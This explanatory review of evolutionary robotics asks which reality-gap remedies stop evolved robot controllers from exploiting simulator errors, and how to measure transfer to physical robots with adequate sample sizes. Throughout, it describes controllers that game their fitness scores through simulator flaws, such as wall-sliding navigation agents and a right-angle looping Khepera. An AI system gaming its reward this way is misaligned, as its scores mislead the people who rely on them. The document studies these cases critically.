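# Which reality-gap methods stopped robot controllers from exploiting simulator errors: the comparative evidence

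## What a simulator exploit is and which remedies were tried

Evolutionary robotics uses a search modeled on natural selection to design robots or, more often, their controllers, the programs that turn sensor readings into motor commands. A controller is often a small neural network. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random controllers, gives each one a score, called its fitness, and makes new controllers by recombining and slightly altering the high scorers. The search needs thousands of scores, sometimes hundreds of thousands. Because physical robots are slow and break, most researchers compute the scores in a simulator and load only the finished controller onto a physical robot, a step called transfer. The physical robot often performs much worse than the simulated one did.

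Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995), in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, describe a case small enough to follow in full. Their robot was a Khepera, a research robot from Lausanne in the shape of a cylinder, 5.8 cm across and 3 cm high. It has two driven wheels and eight infrared sensors that detect nearby objects, six at the front and two at the back. The task was to cover as much ground as possible in a walled arena, 50 cm on a side, without hitting the walls or the four cardboard cylinders standing in it. The fitness formula was

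$$F = V(1 - \sqrt{D})$$

where $V$ is the summed speed of the wheels over a trial and $D$ measures how far the robot turned more to one side than to the other. Fast driving raises the score and a bias to one side lowers it. Nothing in the formula mentions collisions, because the experimenters reasoned that in a cluttered arena a robot has to avoid things in order to go fast and straight.

An evolutionary run is one complete search, from a random start to a final controller. Here, each run began with 64 random networks and used 1,000 fitness evaluations. Each evaluation averaged two 20-second simulated trials, which started at random positions and headings near the middle of the arena. A run took about 40 minutes on a workstation of the time.

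In one of the runs without noise on the simulated sensors and motors, the search found a high-scoring controller that circled the room forever by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. On the physical Khepera, the controller drove in recognizably the same style, but its turns varied, so the robot never settled into the loop. The network was also blind on one side. This did little harm in simulation, presumably because the perfect loop kept objects away from that side, but it caused collisions on the real robot, which strayed from the loop.

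Simulator exploits arise unintentionally because the algorithm ranks networks by score alone. In a simulator without noise, the same situation always produces exactly the same response, which is not true of the robot. A network whose behavior depends on this consistency can still earn a high score, and its offspring then tend to replace those of its neighbors. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (Mouret, Koos and Doncieux, 2013) explains more generally that nothing in an optimizer steers it away from a badly modeled phenomenon that raises performance, whereas an engineer using the same simulator usually knows what it gets wrong and avoids it. Short evaluations make the problem worse. Jakobi and his co-authors noticed that noise-free runs tended to produce strategies that did extremely well or extremely badly depending on where the robot started, and two trials give little basis for telling a good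 strategy from a lucky one.

Some exploits are much cruder. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, report that simulated robots with several jointed parts commonly "explode". The joints come apart in a way the simulator should prevent, and the main body shoots off at high speed. If fitness is distance traveled, a robot that explodes gets a high score.

### Exploits and ordinary inaccuracy

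A simulator exploit is a behavior whose simulated score depends on something the simulator models wrongly or leaves out. This is narrower than the reality gap, which authors define in two ways. Some mean the mismatch between simulator and world. For example, the survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) defines it as the difference between the simulated and the real environment in dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design. Others mean the difference between what a controller does in simulation and what it does on the robot. The second sense is the useful one for judging remedies, because a robot trial can measure it.

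Every simulator is inaccurate, but most inaccuracies do no harm. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) starts from the observation that a simulator has to be right only about the things a given controller relies on. If a robot senses the world only by sonar, it doesn't matter whether the simulator gets the color of the walls wrong. Even an error in something the controller does use may do little damage. A controller that keeps correcting its course from fresh sensor readings can tolerate a somewhat inaccurate sensor model, because the robot will take a slightly different path and still do its job. That is a reality gap but not an exploit. The right-angle turner is different because its strategy fails without perfectly repeatable turns.

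A later experiment separates the two rather well. In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) evolved neural networks for five group tasks in a simulator, then ran them on swarms of twenty e-pucks. These are two-wheeled robots 7 cm across that resemble the Khepera and also have sensors for the shade of the floor beneath them. For comparison, they also tested a random walk that nobody had optimized, in which each robot drives straight until something is in the way, rotates for a random time, and drives on. The networks lost much of their performance on the real robots, while the random walk lost hardly any, even though both used the same simulator and the same robots.

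The authors take this as support for the view that the loss is a kind of overfitting, which means fitting the accidents of the training conditions along with the real pattern. The random walk had little to lose because it scored poorly to begin with, but its paths also looked nearly the same in simulation and reality, while those of the networks did not. The simulator was therefore evidently a fair model of how these robots move when their controller has not been optimized by a search. The comparison cannot show which error each network depended on, or whether it depended on a particular error at all.

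A single simulator can also be more accurate for some controller settings than for others. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux evolved walking patterns for a four-legged robot whose controller had only two adjustable numbers. Over ten runs, the best simulated walkers covered an average of 1,294 mm in ten seconds. The same controllers averaged 411 mm on the robot, with a standard deviation of 425 mm, so some walked fairly well and others hardly moved. The researchers then ran 5,500 trials on the robot and 5,500 in the simulator to map the whole range of settings. They found one region where the walkers did well in both and another where they did well in simulation but very badly in reality.

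They blame the gap mostly on how the simulator models slipping feet, and add that unstable gaits magnify small errors of any kind. That second cause makes an exploit a little harder to define. A gait that depends on feet gripping where real feet slide is an exploit, but a gait so unstable that any small error upsets it also fails on the robot, even though it may not have relied on any particular error.

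### Five remedies, and a sixth

Since the 1990s, researchers have tried five main remedies for simulator exploits. The right-angle turner is a convenient example for illustrating them, but nobody ran these experiments on it, so the outcomes described for it here are inferred from how each method works.

Noise injection, the simplest remedy, adds random variation to the simulated sensors, motors or starting conditions, so that the same situation no longer produces exactly the same response. With motor noise, the ninety-degree turns would have gone wrong inside the simulator, where the blind side would have lowered the network's fitness and other networks would probably have outcompeted it. Random starting positions and headings did not prevent the exploit in the turner's own run, so the choice of what to vary matters. The amount of noise matters too. Jakobi and colleagues also found that a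 light-seeking controller evolved under twice the robot's real noise needed the extra noise to drive forward and jittered uselessly on the real Khepera.

Jakobi's answer to that problem was minimal simulation. The builder decides which interactions between robot and world the task requires, models those roughly, and varies everything else at random between trials. The variation is wide enough that a controller relying on anything outside the modeled interactions cannot score well consistently. The builder also varies the modeled interactions slightly, so that controllers have to tolerate errors in the model. If the simulator had varied how far a given motor command turned the robot, a network tuned to turn ninety degrees might have turned 86 degrees in one trial and 95 in the next, which would have lowered its average score. This works only if the builder realizes that repeatable turning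 needs to be varied. Jakobi calls finding such features the hardest part, because many of them are by-products of how the simulator was written.

A transferability penalty leaves the simulator unchanged and uses the robot to find where the simulator is wrong. Researchers run a few controllers on the robot and compute each one's simulation-to-reality disparity, which measures how far its real behavior departs from its simulated behavior. They then fit a surrogate model, a quick-to-compute formula that predicts the disparity of untested controllers, to these measurements. The evolutionary algorithm then has two objectives, high fitness and low predicted disparity, which often conflict. In the four-legged robot experiment, Mouret and colleagues tested one controller on the robot every twenty generations and limited themselves to about ten such tests.

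A single robot trial of the right-angle turner would have shown its path drifting away from the simulated loop, and the surrogate would then have penalized controllers that resembled it. The size of that penalty is hard to estimate. The 1995 experimenters judged by eye how well each controller's real behavior matched its simulated behavior, and they gave this one 5 out of 10. A penalty based on a similar measure might not have eliminated it if its simulated score was high enough. The surrogate would also have needed a description of behavior that distinguished the turner from controllers that transfer well.

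Simulator co-evolution uses robot trials to correct the simulator. Lipson, Bongard and colleagues (2006) describe the method in *Evolutionary Robotics for Legged Machines*. The method first evolves a controller in a rough simulator and tries the best one once on the robot. If the robot does not behave as expected, the method evolves a set of simulators, scoring each by how well it reproduces the sensor readings just recorded. It then evolves a new controller in the best simulator and repeats the cycle until a controller works.

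For the right-angle turner, the result would have depended on which quantities in the simulator the experimenter allowed to change. In one of Lipson's examples, these were the masses of body parts and the time lags of sensors. A simulator with only fixed quantities like these could be adjusted to match the Khepera's average turn of, say, 88 degrees, but the next run could then find another loop that relied on turns of exactly that angle. The exploit would go away only if the amount of random variation were also adjustable.

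Hardware evaluation scores every controller on the physical robot, so there is no simulator to exploit. The turner could never have earned its fitness this way, because an exact ninety-degree loop does not exist on a real robot. But hardware evaluation is slow. The run that produced the turner involved 40,000 seconds of driving, which took 40 minutes in simulation but would have taken a little over eleven hours on a real robot, even without pauses. Jakobi cites an experiment by Floreano and Mondada in which navigation without collisions, a comparable skill, took 65 hours to evolve on a real Khepera. Lipson and colleagues add that the trials wear out the machine, and Sofge, Potter and colleagues (2007), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Evolutionary Robotics*, warn that a bad early controller could damage the robot or injure a bystander.

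The sixth remedy, which entered the comparison later from work on robot swarms, restricts what the controller can be and leaves the simulator and the scoring unchanged. Alongside their neural networks, Hasselmann and colleagues tested a method named Chocolate, which builds each controller from six ready-made behaviors, such as moving toward a light, and six ready-made conditions for switching between them. The search can combine these parts and tune a few settings, but it cannot invent a new way of steering. If the Khepera's only means of avoiding obstacles had been a hand-written routine that used all eight sensors, no run could have produced a controller that was blind on one side. The drawback is that the search also cannot find good strategies that the parts are unable to express.

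### What a working robot proves

All six remedies are plausible, and for several there are reports of robots that did their task after someone applied the remedy. These reports are weaker evidence than they seem, because a controller can transfer well without any remedy. One of the five noise-free runs produced the right-angle turner, but another, which also used no other remedy, produced a controller that the experimenters rated 8 out of 10 for the match between simulation and reality. If someone had added a remedy to that run and reported the robot's success, the remedy would have got the credit.

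There may have been no exploit to remove, either because the simulator was accurate enough for the task or because the search happened to settle on a strategy that did not depend on its errors. Evolutionary runs start from random populations, so two runs with identical settings can produce quite different controllers. To tell whether a remedy removed exploits, we need to know how often they occur without it. This requires a simulation-only control, which repeats the task over several runs in the same basic simulator without the remedy and then tests the final controllers on the physical robot.

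## How to measure transfer and recognize an exploit

In a simulation-only control, researchers finish by running the controllers on a robot and deciding whether they transferred. They have judged transfer in at least six ways, and the same controller can pass by one and fail by another.

### Resemblance and task success

In 1995, Jakobi and his co-authors watched the robot and scored how closely its behavior resembled what it had done in the simulator. An observer can notice changes that a fitness score would not reflect, such as the right-angle turner's irregular turns. But the scores depend on who is watching, and an observer who knows which controllers evolved with a remedy may score them more generously. A high score also doesn't mean that the behavior is good, because a robot that sits still both in simulation and in reality would get a perfect score.

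Jakobi had dropped this criterion by 1997. By his new definition, a controller has crossed the reality gap if the robot does what the controller evolved to do, even if it behaves somewhat differently than in simulation. He compares this to firing a shotgun at a barn door from five paces, where the aim can be off by a meter without mattering. He admits that the verdict may be somewhat subjective but expects it to be uncontroversial. That will often be true, for example when the task is to steer to a target. The right-angle turner is harder to judge because it drove around the arena as intended but hit things on its blind side, so the verdict depends on how many collisions we allow.

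Task success is the right measure for someone who only needs a working robot. It is too lenient for judging whether a remedy removed exploits, because a controller can lose much of its performance and still do the task.

### Comparing scores

According to Jakobi, Miglino, Lund and Nolfi (1995) compared each controller's fitness in simulation with its fitness in reality. He did not adopt their criterion because the comparison is not always possible. Even when it is possible, it takes some equipment, because a simulator always has the robot's exact position, but an experimenter has to measure it. In the thesis *Robots Need Some Education*, Van Diggelen (2025) tracked walking robots with an overhead camera, counted the pixels they crossed, and converted these to centimeters using a measuring tape.

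We can measure transfer as the share of simulated fitness that the robot keeps or as the size of the drop. The four-legged robot of Mouret and colleagues kept 32% of its simulated distance on average, a drop of 883 mm. The two measures can rank controllers differently. If a fast walker goes from 10 cm/s in simulation to 7 cm/s on the robot, and a slow one goes from 2 cm/s to 0.5 cm/s, the fast walker has the larger drop (3 cm/s against 1.5 cm/s) but keeps a larger share of its speed (70% against 25%).

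Both figures can also make a poor controller look good. A third walker that moves at 3 cm/s both in simulation and on the robot has no gap, yet the fast walker is more than twice as quick on the robot. A remedy could therefore shrink the gap just by making the search return less fit controllers. To judge a remedy, we need the fitness on the robot as well as the gap.

Van Diggelen defines the gap as the absolute difference between the simulated speed and the mean speed over three real trials, so a robot that moves faster in reality than in simulation also has a gap. Keeping the sign would be better for detecting exploits, because an exploit raises the simulated score above the real one.

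### Comparing paths

A trajectory comparison looks at the whole trial instead of its outcome. Mouret and colleagues recorded the position of the center of their robot throughout a trial, in simulation and in reality, and added up the squared distances between corresponding points:

$$D = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert p_t^{\text{sim}} - p_t^{\text{real}} \rVert^2$$

Here $p_t^{\text{sim}}$ and $p_t^{\text{real}}$ are the positions at recording $t$, and $T$ is the number of recordings. This is their simulation-to-reality disparity.

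In an invented task, a robot has to stop within 10 cm of a mark 90 cm ahead. In simulation, it walks straight to the mark under both controller A and controller B. The table gives the robot's position under each controller at four moments, in centimeters forward and then sideways.

| Recording | Both in simulation | A on the robot | Squared distance | B on the robot | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
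| 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (30, 0) | (20, 30) | 1,000 | (25, 0) | 25 |
| 3 | (60, 0) | (60, 40) | 1,600 | (50, 0) | 100 |
| 4 | (90, 0) | (90, 0) | 0 | (75, 0) | 225 |
| Sum | | | 2,600 | | 350 |

Controller A swings far out to one side but still ends exactly on the mark, so it does the task. If fitness is distance from the start, it also keeps all of its fitness. Controller B follows the simulated line but walks a little too slowly and fails the task by 5 cm. A's disparity is still more than seven times B's.

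A trivial difference can also produce a large disparity. A robot that follows the simulated line perfectly but starts one recording late would be at 0, 0, 30 and 60 cm. Its disparity would be 2,700, slightly higher than the disparity from A's detour.

In the full paper on the method, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013) call the measure a normalized mean square error, but their formula is a sum that is not divided by the number of recordings. The mean would be 650 for A and 87.5 for B. Within one experiment, the sum and the mean rank controllers identically as long as every trial has the same number of recordings. The difference matters when comparing disparities between experiments or applying a cutoff from one experiment to another, because recording the same two paths ten times as often would make the sum roughly ten times as large.

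Besides positions, Mouret and colleagues suggest comparing the angle of each joint over time or the moments when the feet touch the ground. They say the best choice depends heavily on the task and the simulator. For their own robot, they mapped disparity over the whole range of controller settings twice, once from the difference in distance covered and once from the trajectories. Both maps marked the same high-scoring region of the simulator as one that does not transfer, so the choice made little difference in the region that mattered most.

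Controller A is hypothetical, but researchers see the same thing on current robots. *X2Real* (2026), which describes a simulator for testing robot arms, reports that one controller put a spoon into a bowl in 80% of simulated trials and 100% of real ones, but did it differently in simulation than in reality. This is excellent transfer when measured by task success, but a comparison of arm movements would presumably have shown a large disparity.

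### Comparing rankings

The sixth measure evaluates a simulator rather than a controller. Researchers test several controllers in simulation and on the robot, then check whether those that do better in simulation also do better on the robot. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) uses the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. It is 1 when the pairs of scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and near 0 when the two sets have no linear relationship. The correlation can be 1 even when the gap is large, as when three controllers score 4, 6 and 8 in simulation but only half as much, 2, 3 and 4, on the robot.

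Their study is also one of the best-documented cases of an exploit. The controllers were neural networks that had to drive a robot to a given point in an unfamiliar room. Reinforcement learning adjusted each network by trial and error to raise a reward, rather than evolving a population, but the incentive to use simulator errors is the same. The simulator, Habitat, had hosted a simulation-only navigation contest in 2019, and the researchers wanted to know whether rankings from such a contest would hold on a physical robot.

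The researchers arranged cardboard obstacles in three layouts in a 6.5 by 10 m room, scanned the room in 3D, and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. They then ran nine controllers on the same routes in the real room and in simulation. The 405 robot trials took about six minutes each, or 40.5 hours in total. A trial counted as a success if the robot stopped within 20 cm of the goal. A second score, SPL, was zero for a failure, and for a success it was lower the longer the robot's path was compared with the shortest possible one.

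Under the contest's settings, the correlation between results in simulation and on the robot was 0.18 for success and 0.603 for SPL. Nearly all the controllers succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely. Of the 36 possible pairs of controllers, 9 changed order by SPL between simulation and the robot.

The researchers traced part of the problem to how Habitat handles collisions. When a simulated robot drove into a wall, it slid along the wall instead of stopping. Habitat then measured the distance traveled as a straight line from the start of the slide to its end, even if that line passed through the wall. The networks had learned to exploit this, and some of their measured paths were shorter than the shortest physically possible path. A real robot of this type has bump sensors that stop it on contact.

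With sliding turned off in the simulator and no random variation in the simulated movements, the correlation rose to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for SPL, and the number of reversed pairs fell to 5. The controllers and their robot results were the same as before.

I̶t̶ ̶w̶o̶u̶l̶d̶ be a mistake to read those figures too precisely.

With only nine controllers, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.18 runs from about −0.55 to 0.75, and the interval for 0.844 runs from about 0.41 to 0.97. The researchers chose the new settings by trying 22 combinations of sliding and movement noise and keeping the one with the highest correlation. They did not test those settings on other controllers or in another room, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated.

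Later studies report high correlations when the simulation closely copies the real setup. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared vision networks in simulation and on robots whose controllers had learned from real demonstrations. The correlation between simulated and real performance was −0.475 for a general set of simulated tasks and 0.895 for simulations built to match the real experiments.

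The figures from 2026 are mostly of the second kind. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 for four types of controller on three tasks. Simulated and real success rates were also close to equal, so the simulator predicted the scores fairly well and not just their order. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.96 for picking up objects, based on 752 real trials. For opening and closing things, where there were fewer real trials, the correlations were positive but less certain. *X2Real* reports 0.96 for success on general handling tasks and 0.74 across all its tasks. It appears to have used a single controller. If so, its correlations are evidence that the simulator can distinguish easy tasks from hard ones, but not that it can distinguish good controllers from bad ones.

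These results do not carry over directly to evolved controllers. The controller in *X2Real* had trained on no simulated data, so it could not have learned the simulator's errors. Simulator scores can be accurate for such a controller but misleading for one that a search has selected for scoring well in that same simulator. Evolved controllers are selected this way, as were the ones that slid along Habitat's walls.

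### Finding the cause of a gap

All six measures record some mismatch between simulation and robot. An exploit can cause this mismatch, but so can physical faults, which can slow a robot even if its controller exploits nothing. *Learning Directed Locomotion in Modular Robots with Evolvable Morphologies* (2020) found that most of its physical robots scored below their simulated versions. Its explanations include joints left loose by hand assembly, parts whose weight differed from the model, and batteries that were running down.

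The most direct test for an exploit is to look for the mechanism. Van Diggelen compared the simulated and real movements of six robots with different bodies, all built from the same modules. Two of them, Blokky and Salamander, slid across the simulated floor by exploiting how the simulator models contact. Stingray slipped less on the real floor because the simulated friction was different. Snake moved by rolling sideways, which was so unstable that a small disturbance could change the result completely. Only Blokky and Salamander's sliding is clearly an exploit, and even for these two, watching the robots suggests a plausible cause but doesn't show how much of the score depended on it.

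We can test whether a suspected simulator error contributes to the reality gap by correcting it. We first score the existing controllers again in the corrected simulator. If their scores fall, they were benefiting from the error. We then evolve new controllers in the corrected simulator and run them on the robot. If they transfer better than the old ones, the error was contributing to the gap.

In the first stage, Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off and tested the controllers on a large collection of scanned buildings. The three controllers that had trained with sliding lost an average of 0.27 in SPL, while the six that had trained without it lost 0.17. Sliding therefore helped both groups, presumably because every controller sometimes bumps into things, but it gave more help to the controllers that could learn to use it during training.

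The evidence for the second stage is much weaker. In the real room, the three controllers trained with sliding averaged an SPL of 0.61. Those trained without it averaged 0.61 or 0.48, depending on the amount of movement noise in training. Among the three controllers that worked directly from color images, without measured or estimated depth, the one trained with sliding did best. This is surprising because the paper says that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" in the real world. But the controllers trained with sliding had also trained without noise, so we can't separate the two effects. The study shows convincingly that sliding inflated simulated scores, but not that removing it from training produces better robots.

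Someone also has to suspect an error before they can correct it. Jakobi gives the example of a sensor that returns some value between 0 and 13 when it points in a certain direction. A programmer might reasonably make the simulated sensor always return 7. A controller can then come to depend on this regularity, which the real sensor lacks, without anyone noticing.

A third test tracks performance on the real robot over the generations. If a search relies more and more on simulator errors, simulated fitness should keep rising while real fitness levels off or falls. Van Diggelen and colleagues ran this test on their six bodies. The controllers sent rhythmic signals to the joints, and fitness was average speed over 30 seconds. For each body, they ran evolution 31 times, with 100 generations of 60 controllers per run. At every tenth generation, they took the best controller from each run and tested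 the one with the median score three times on the physical robot. They also tested the best controller overall, for a total of 33 real trials per body.

They expected the gap to grow, and the trend line sloped upward for all six bodies. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the gap that the trend line accounts for.

| Body | Mean gap (cm/s) | Growth per generation (cm/s) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
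| Gecko | 1.04 | 0.004 | 0.052 |
| Spider | 1.09 | 0.009 | 0.202 |
| Stingray | 1.82 | 0.004 | 0.466 |
| Blokky | 1.92 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Salamander | 2.25 | 0.011 | 0.559 |
| Snake | 2.27 | 0.006 | 0.021 |

The trend across generations explains almost none of the variation for Blokky, Snake and Gecko. It is clearest for Salamander, at about 1 cm/s between generations 10 and 100. Gecko and Spider, the two four-legged bodies, had the smallest gaps, but van Diggelen notes that six bodies are too few to establish a pattern.

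A growing gap between simulated and real speed also does not by itself show that a controller is exploiting the simulator. If a robot always reaches 60% of its simulated speed, perhaps because its motors are weak, the gap grows from 0.4 to 1.6 cm/s as simulated speed rises from 1 to 4 cm/s. The real speeds are more informative. For Gecko, Snake and Spider, they followed the simulated speeds at first and then fell behind around the fiftieth generation, which is roughly what we would expect if later improvements depended on simulator errors.

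Even this evidence is not conclusive. The median controller can come from a different run each time, so the successive tests do not follow one search as it develops. The best controllers overall, which van Diggelen expected to be the most overfitted, did not lose more performance than the median ones. Van Diggelen takes this to suggest that overfitting did not cause the gap, but also attributes the gap's later growth in Gecko, Snake and Spider to overfitting.

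The researchers treated vertical movement as a warning sign of exploits, so they then evolved bodies and controllers together again with a fitness penalty for it. The new population shifted toward body shapes for which the researchers predicted a smaller gap. They did not build any of these robots, so nobody knows whether the gap shrank. The penalty is a little odd, since more vertical movement had been associated with a smaller gap in Gecko and Spider.

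The last test is to run a controller that no search has optimized, like the random walk in the swarm experiment. Ordinary simulator inaccuracies should affect it too, so if it transfers well, they are less likely to explain why the other controllers lost performance.

Van Diggelen's study had no such baseline, which would have helped with Blokky, Salamander and Stingray. Their gaps were large from the earliest tests, and van Diggelen interprets this as exploitation of the simulator from the start. An inaccurate model of how these bodies move would also produce large early gaps. The first robot test can't distinguish between these explanations because it came at the tenth generation, when each run had already scored about 600 controllers. Testing a few random controllers on each robot might have distinguished between them.

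## Counting the runs and the robots left out

In a 2003 experiment, Quinn and colleagues evolved controllers that made three Khepera robots move as a group. *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* (Francesca and Birattari, 2016) reports that they tried ten of the evolved controllers on the robots and gave the best one 100 trials. Those trials are good evidence of how reliable that controller is, but almost none of how often the method would produce another as good, because they all test the product of a single evolutionary run. The sample for judging the method is ten controllers, or fewer if some came from the same run.

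### Why more trials do not replace more runs

Robot scores vary because different runs end in different controllers and because the same controller does better in some trials than in others. If researchers do $n$ runs and test the final controller of each one $k$ times, the variance of their average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{trial}}^2}{nk}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between controllers and $\sigma_{\text{trial}}$ is the standard deviation between trials of one controller. Extra trials of the same controllers shrink only the second term.

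Suppose that scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points between controllers and also between trials of the same controller, and that a laboratory can carry out 100 robot trials. If it tests one controller 100 times, the standard error, which is roughly how far the measured average is likely to be from the method's true average, is 20.1 points. Testing ten controllers ten times each reduces it to 6.6 points, and testing 100 controllers once each reduces it to 2.8. But each new controller requires another run, and also another robot if the robot's body evolves too. Some repetition is therefore sensible, but it doesn't make up for having few runs.

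The Habitat navigation study had 45 robot trials for each of its nine controllers, which is plenty for ranking them. But its comparison of training with and without wall-sliding had three controllers on one side and six on the other.

A method may do well on one task and badly on another, and no number of runs on the first task will reveal this. In *Minimizing the variance in the estimation of the performance of a method*, Ligot, Cotorruelo and colleagues therefore compared two ways of designing swarm controllers on 30 computer-generated missions, both in simulation and on robots.

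### How many controllers reached a robot

Francesca and Birattari found that researchers who evolve swarm controllers most often do ten runs, and that many never test the results on robots. When they do, the tests are often "isolated demonstrations" rather than experiments large enough for statistics. Their review describes 17 individual studies in which the design was finished before the robots started work, and 11 of these used physical robots. Since the reviewers picked notable studies, the share in the whole literature may well be lower. Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis wrote in 2017 that most evolutionary robotics experiments still happened in simulation. According to Robohub's *Robot bodies and how to evolve them* (2015), the physical robots with evolved bodies could "be counted on the fingers of one hand", though this was an impression and not a survey.

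The table below shows what some of the main studies tested. It relies on Francesca and Birattari's descriptions for four swarm studies: Christensen and Dorigo (2006), Baldassarre and colleagues (2007), Trianni and Nolfi (2009), and Gauci and colleagues (2014). The first three used s-bots, research robots that can connect to one another. Lipson and Pollack (2000), in *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, evolved bodies and controllers together. Kriegman, Mohammadi Nasab and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs*, varied the body and kept the controller fixed. The last row covers the six-body walking study by van Diggelen, Ferrante and colleagues.

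| Study | Runs per condition | Robots | Controllers tested on robots | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jakobi and colleagues (1995) | 5 | 1 Khepera | 5 per condition | one from each run |
| Lipson and Pollack | several, no number given | 3 printed machines | 3 | picked from the top performers |
| Christensen and Dorigo (2006) | 20 | 3 s-bots | 1 | best of 20 runs, using the best of three algorithms |
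| Baldassarre and colleagues (2007) | 20 | 4 s-bots | 1 | best of 20 runs |
| Trianni and Nolfi (2009) | 20 | 2 or 3 s-bots | 1 | best of 20 runs |
| Mouret and colleagues (2013), simulation-only control | 10 | 1 four-legged robot | 10 | best from each run |
| Gauci and colleagues (2014) | 10 | 5 e-pucks | 10 | best from each run |
| Kriegman and colleagues | none; simulated all 6,561 designs | 9 soft robots | 1, in nine bodies | no rule given |
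| van Diggelen and colleagues | 31 | 6 bodies | 11 per body | median of the runs at every tenth generation, plus the best overall |

A study can have a large number in the second column and a small one in the fourth. The three s-bot studies did 20 runs per condition, but each has a sample of one as a test of transfer. Van Diggelen and colleagues tested median controllers, which are a better guide to typical results than the best ones would be, but they are medians by speed in simulation. We don't know how the other 30 controllers at each stage would have done on the robot.

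Kriegman and colleagues compiled a wider tally of 24 earlier papers from 1994 to 2019, including many on reinforcement learning. By their count, 11 papers transferred a single controller and 21 transferred three or fewer. The tally is only a rough guide. It lists two controllers for the 1995 Khepera paper, but the experimenters rated more than two on the robot, so that entry probably counts tasks. It also includes a soft robot that changed shape as it had in simulation but could not move from the spot.

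### What small samples can show

Suppose that researchers do ten runs with some remedy, test the final controller from each on a robot, and see three succeed. The observed success rate is 30%, but the method's true rate could be quite different. An exact 95% interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Its lower end is the rate $p$ at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

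$$\sum_{i=3}^{10}\binom{10}{i}p^i(1-p)^{10-i} = 0.025$$

Three successes in ten runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the method's true success rate. At the upper end, three or fewer successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. The result could therefore come from a method that rarely works or from one that works about two times in three.

The interval for a perfect record is easier to calculate. For ten successes out of ten, the upper end is 100% and the lower end solves $p^{10} = 0.025$, which gives 69%, so the result is compatible with a method that fails almost one time in three. For three out of three the interval runs from 29% to 100%, and for a single success it runs from 2.5% to 100%. All these intervals assume that the controllers are a fair sample of what the method produces, so they don't apply to controllers chosen because they worked.

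Intervals for distances use a different formula but can be just as wide. Mouret and colleagues' ten simulation-only walkers covered a mean real distance of 411 mm, with a standard deviation of 425 mm. The usual 95% interval for that mean is about 107 to 715 mm, though it is only approximate because the distances did not follow a bell curve. Even the upper end is far below the simulated average, so ten runs were enough to show a reality gap. But the interval is too wide to distinguish between two remedies that both help somewhat.

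Now suppose that the researchers keep trying controllers on the robot and show us only one that works. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If a method fails nine times in ten, 20 independent tries will produce at least one working robot 88% of the time. So a video of one working robot is weak evidence for a method unless we know how many controllers its makers tried. Real tries are often not independent, because controllers from the same flawed simulator may all fail for the same reason, which lowers the chance that at least one works.

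If the experimenters picked the controller by its simulated score, before they saw it on a robot, the formula doesn't apply to the s-bot studies, and one success counts as one success in one try.

Comparing two methods takes far more runs than most people expect. If their true success rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, with average $\bar{p}$, the number of runs needed for each method is approximately

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

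The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means that if the methods were equally good, we would wrongly declare a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference if it exists. To tell 70% from 90%, the formula gives

$$n = \frac{(1.96 \times 0.566 + 0.84 \times 0.548)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 62$$

That is 62 runs for each method, or 124 in total, each with a test on the robot. No entry in the table above has nearly as many.

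With ten runs per method, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, has only about a 6% chance of detecting this difference. Even if one method succeeds in all ten runs, the other has to fail in at least five for the difference to be significant. So a ten-run comparison that finds no significant difference does not show that the methods work equally well.

Researchers can detect a difference between methods with fewer runs if they record a distance or a score instead of just success or failure. About 17 runs per method give 80% power to detect a difference as large as the standard deviation between runs. For walkers as variable as the ones above, that difference would be 425 mm, which is more than their average distance on the robot.

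### Which designs the researchers built

These calculations assume that the tested controllers represent the method. *Evolutionary robotics* (Bongard, 2013) describes the usual practice as evolving robots in a simulator and manufacturing physical versions of the best ones. This is a demanding test if "best" means the highest simulated score, because we expect to find exploits among the top scorers. It is much easier if someone builds only the high scorers that seem likely to work.

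Lipson and Pollack's experiment falls between these. Their robots had no sensors and consisted of bars, motors that lengthened or shortened some of the bars, and a small neural network that drove the motors. Each run started with 200 empty designs and continued for 300 to 600 generations. Fitness was the distance the robot's center of mass moved during 12 cycles of the network. The researchers then selected robots from "those with winning performance", 3D-printed their bodies and snapped in the motors by hand. The paper doesn't give the number of candidates or explain how the researchers chose among them.

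Three physical machines had been built by publication. They were smaller than the simulated ones, so the real distances below are corrected for scale.

| Machine | Simulated distance (cm) | Real distance (cm) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 | almost 100% |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 | 38% |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 | 27% |

All three machines moved by the same mechanical principle as in simulation, so Lipson and Pollack's statement that they "faithfully reproduced their virtual ancestors' behaviour" is fair as a description of how they moved. However, two of the three travelled less than 40% as far as they had in simulation. The tetrahedron, which had the lowest simulated score, went the farthest in reality.

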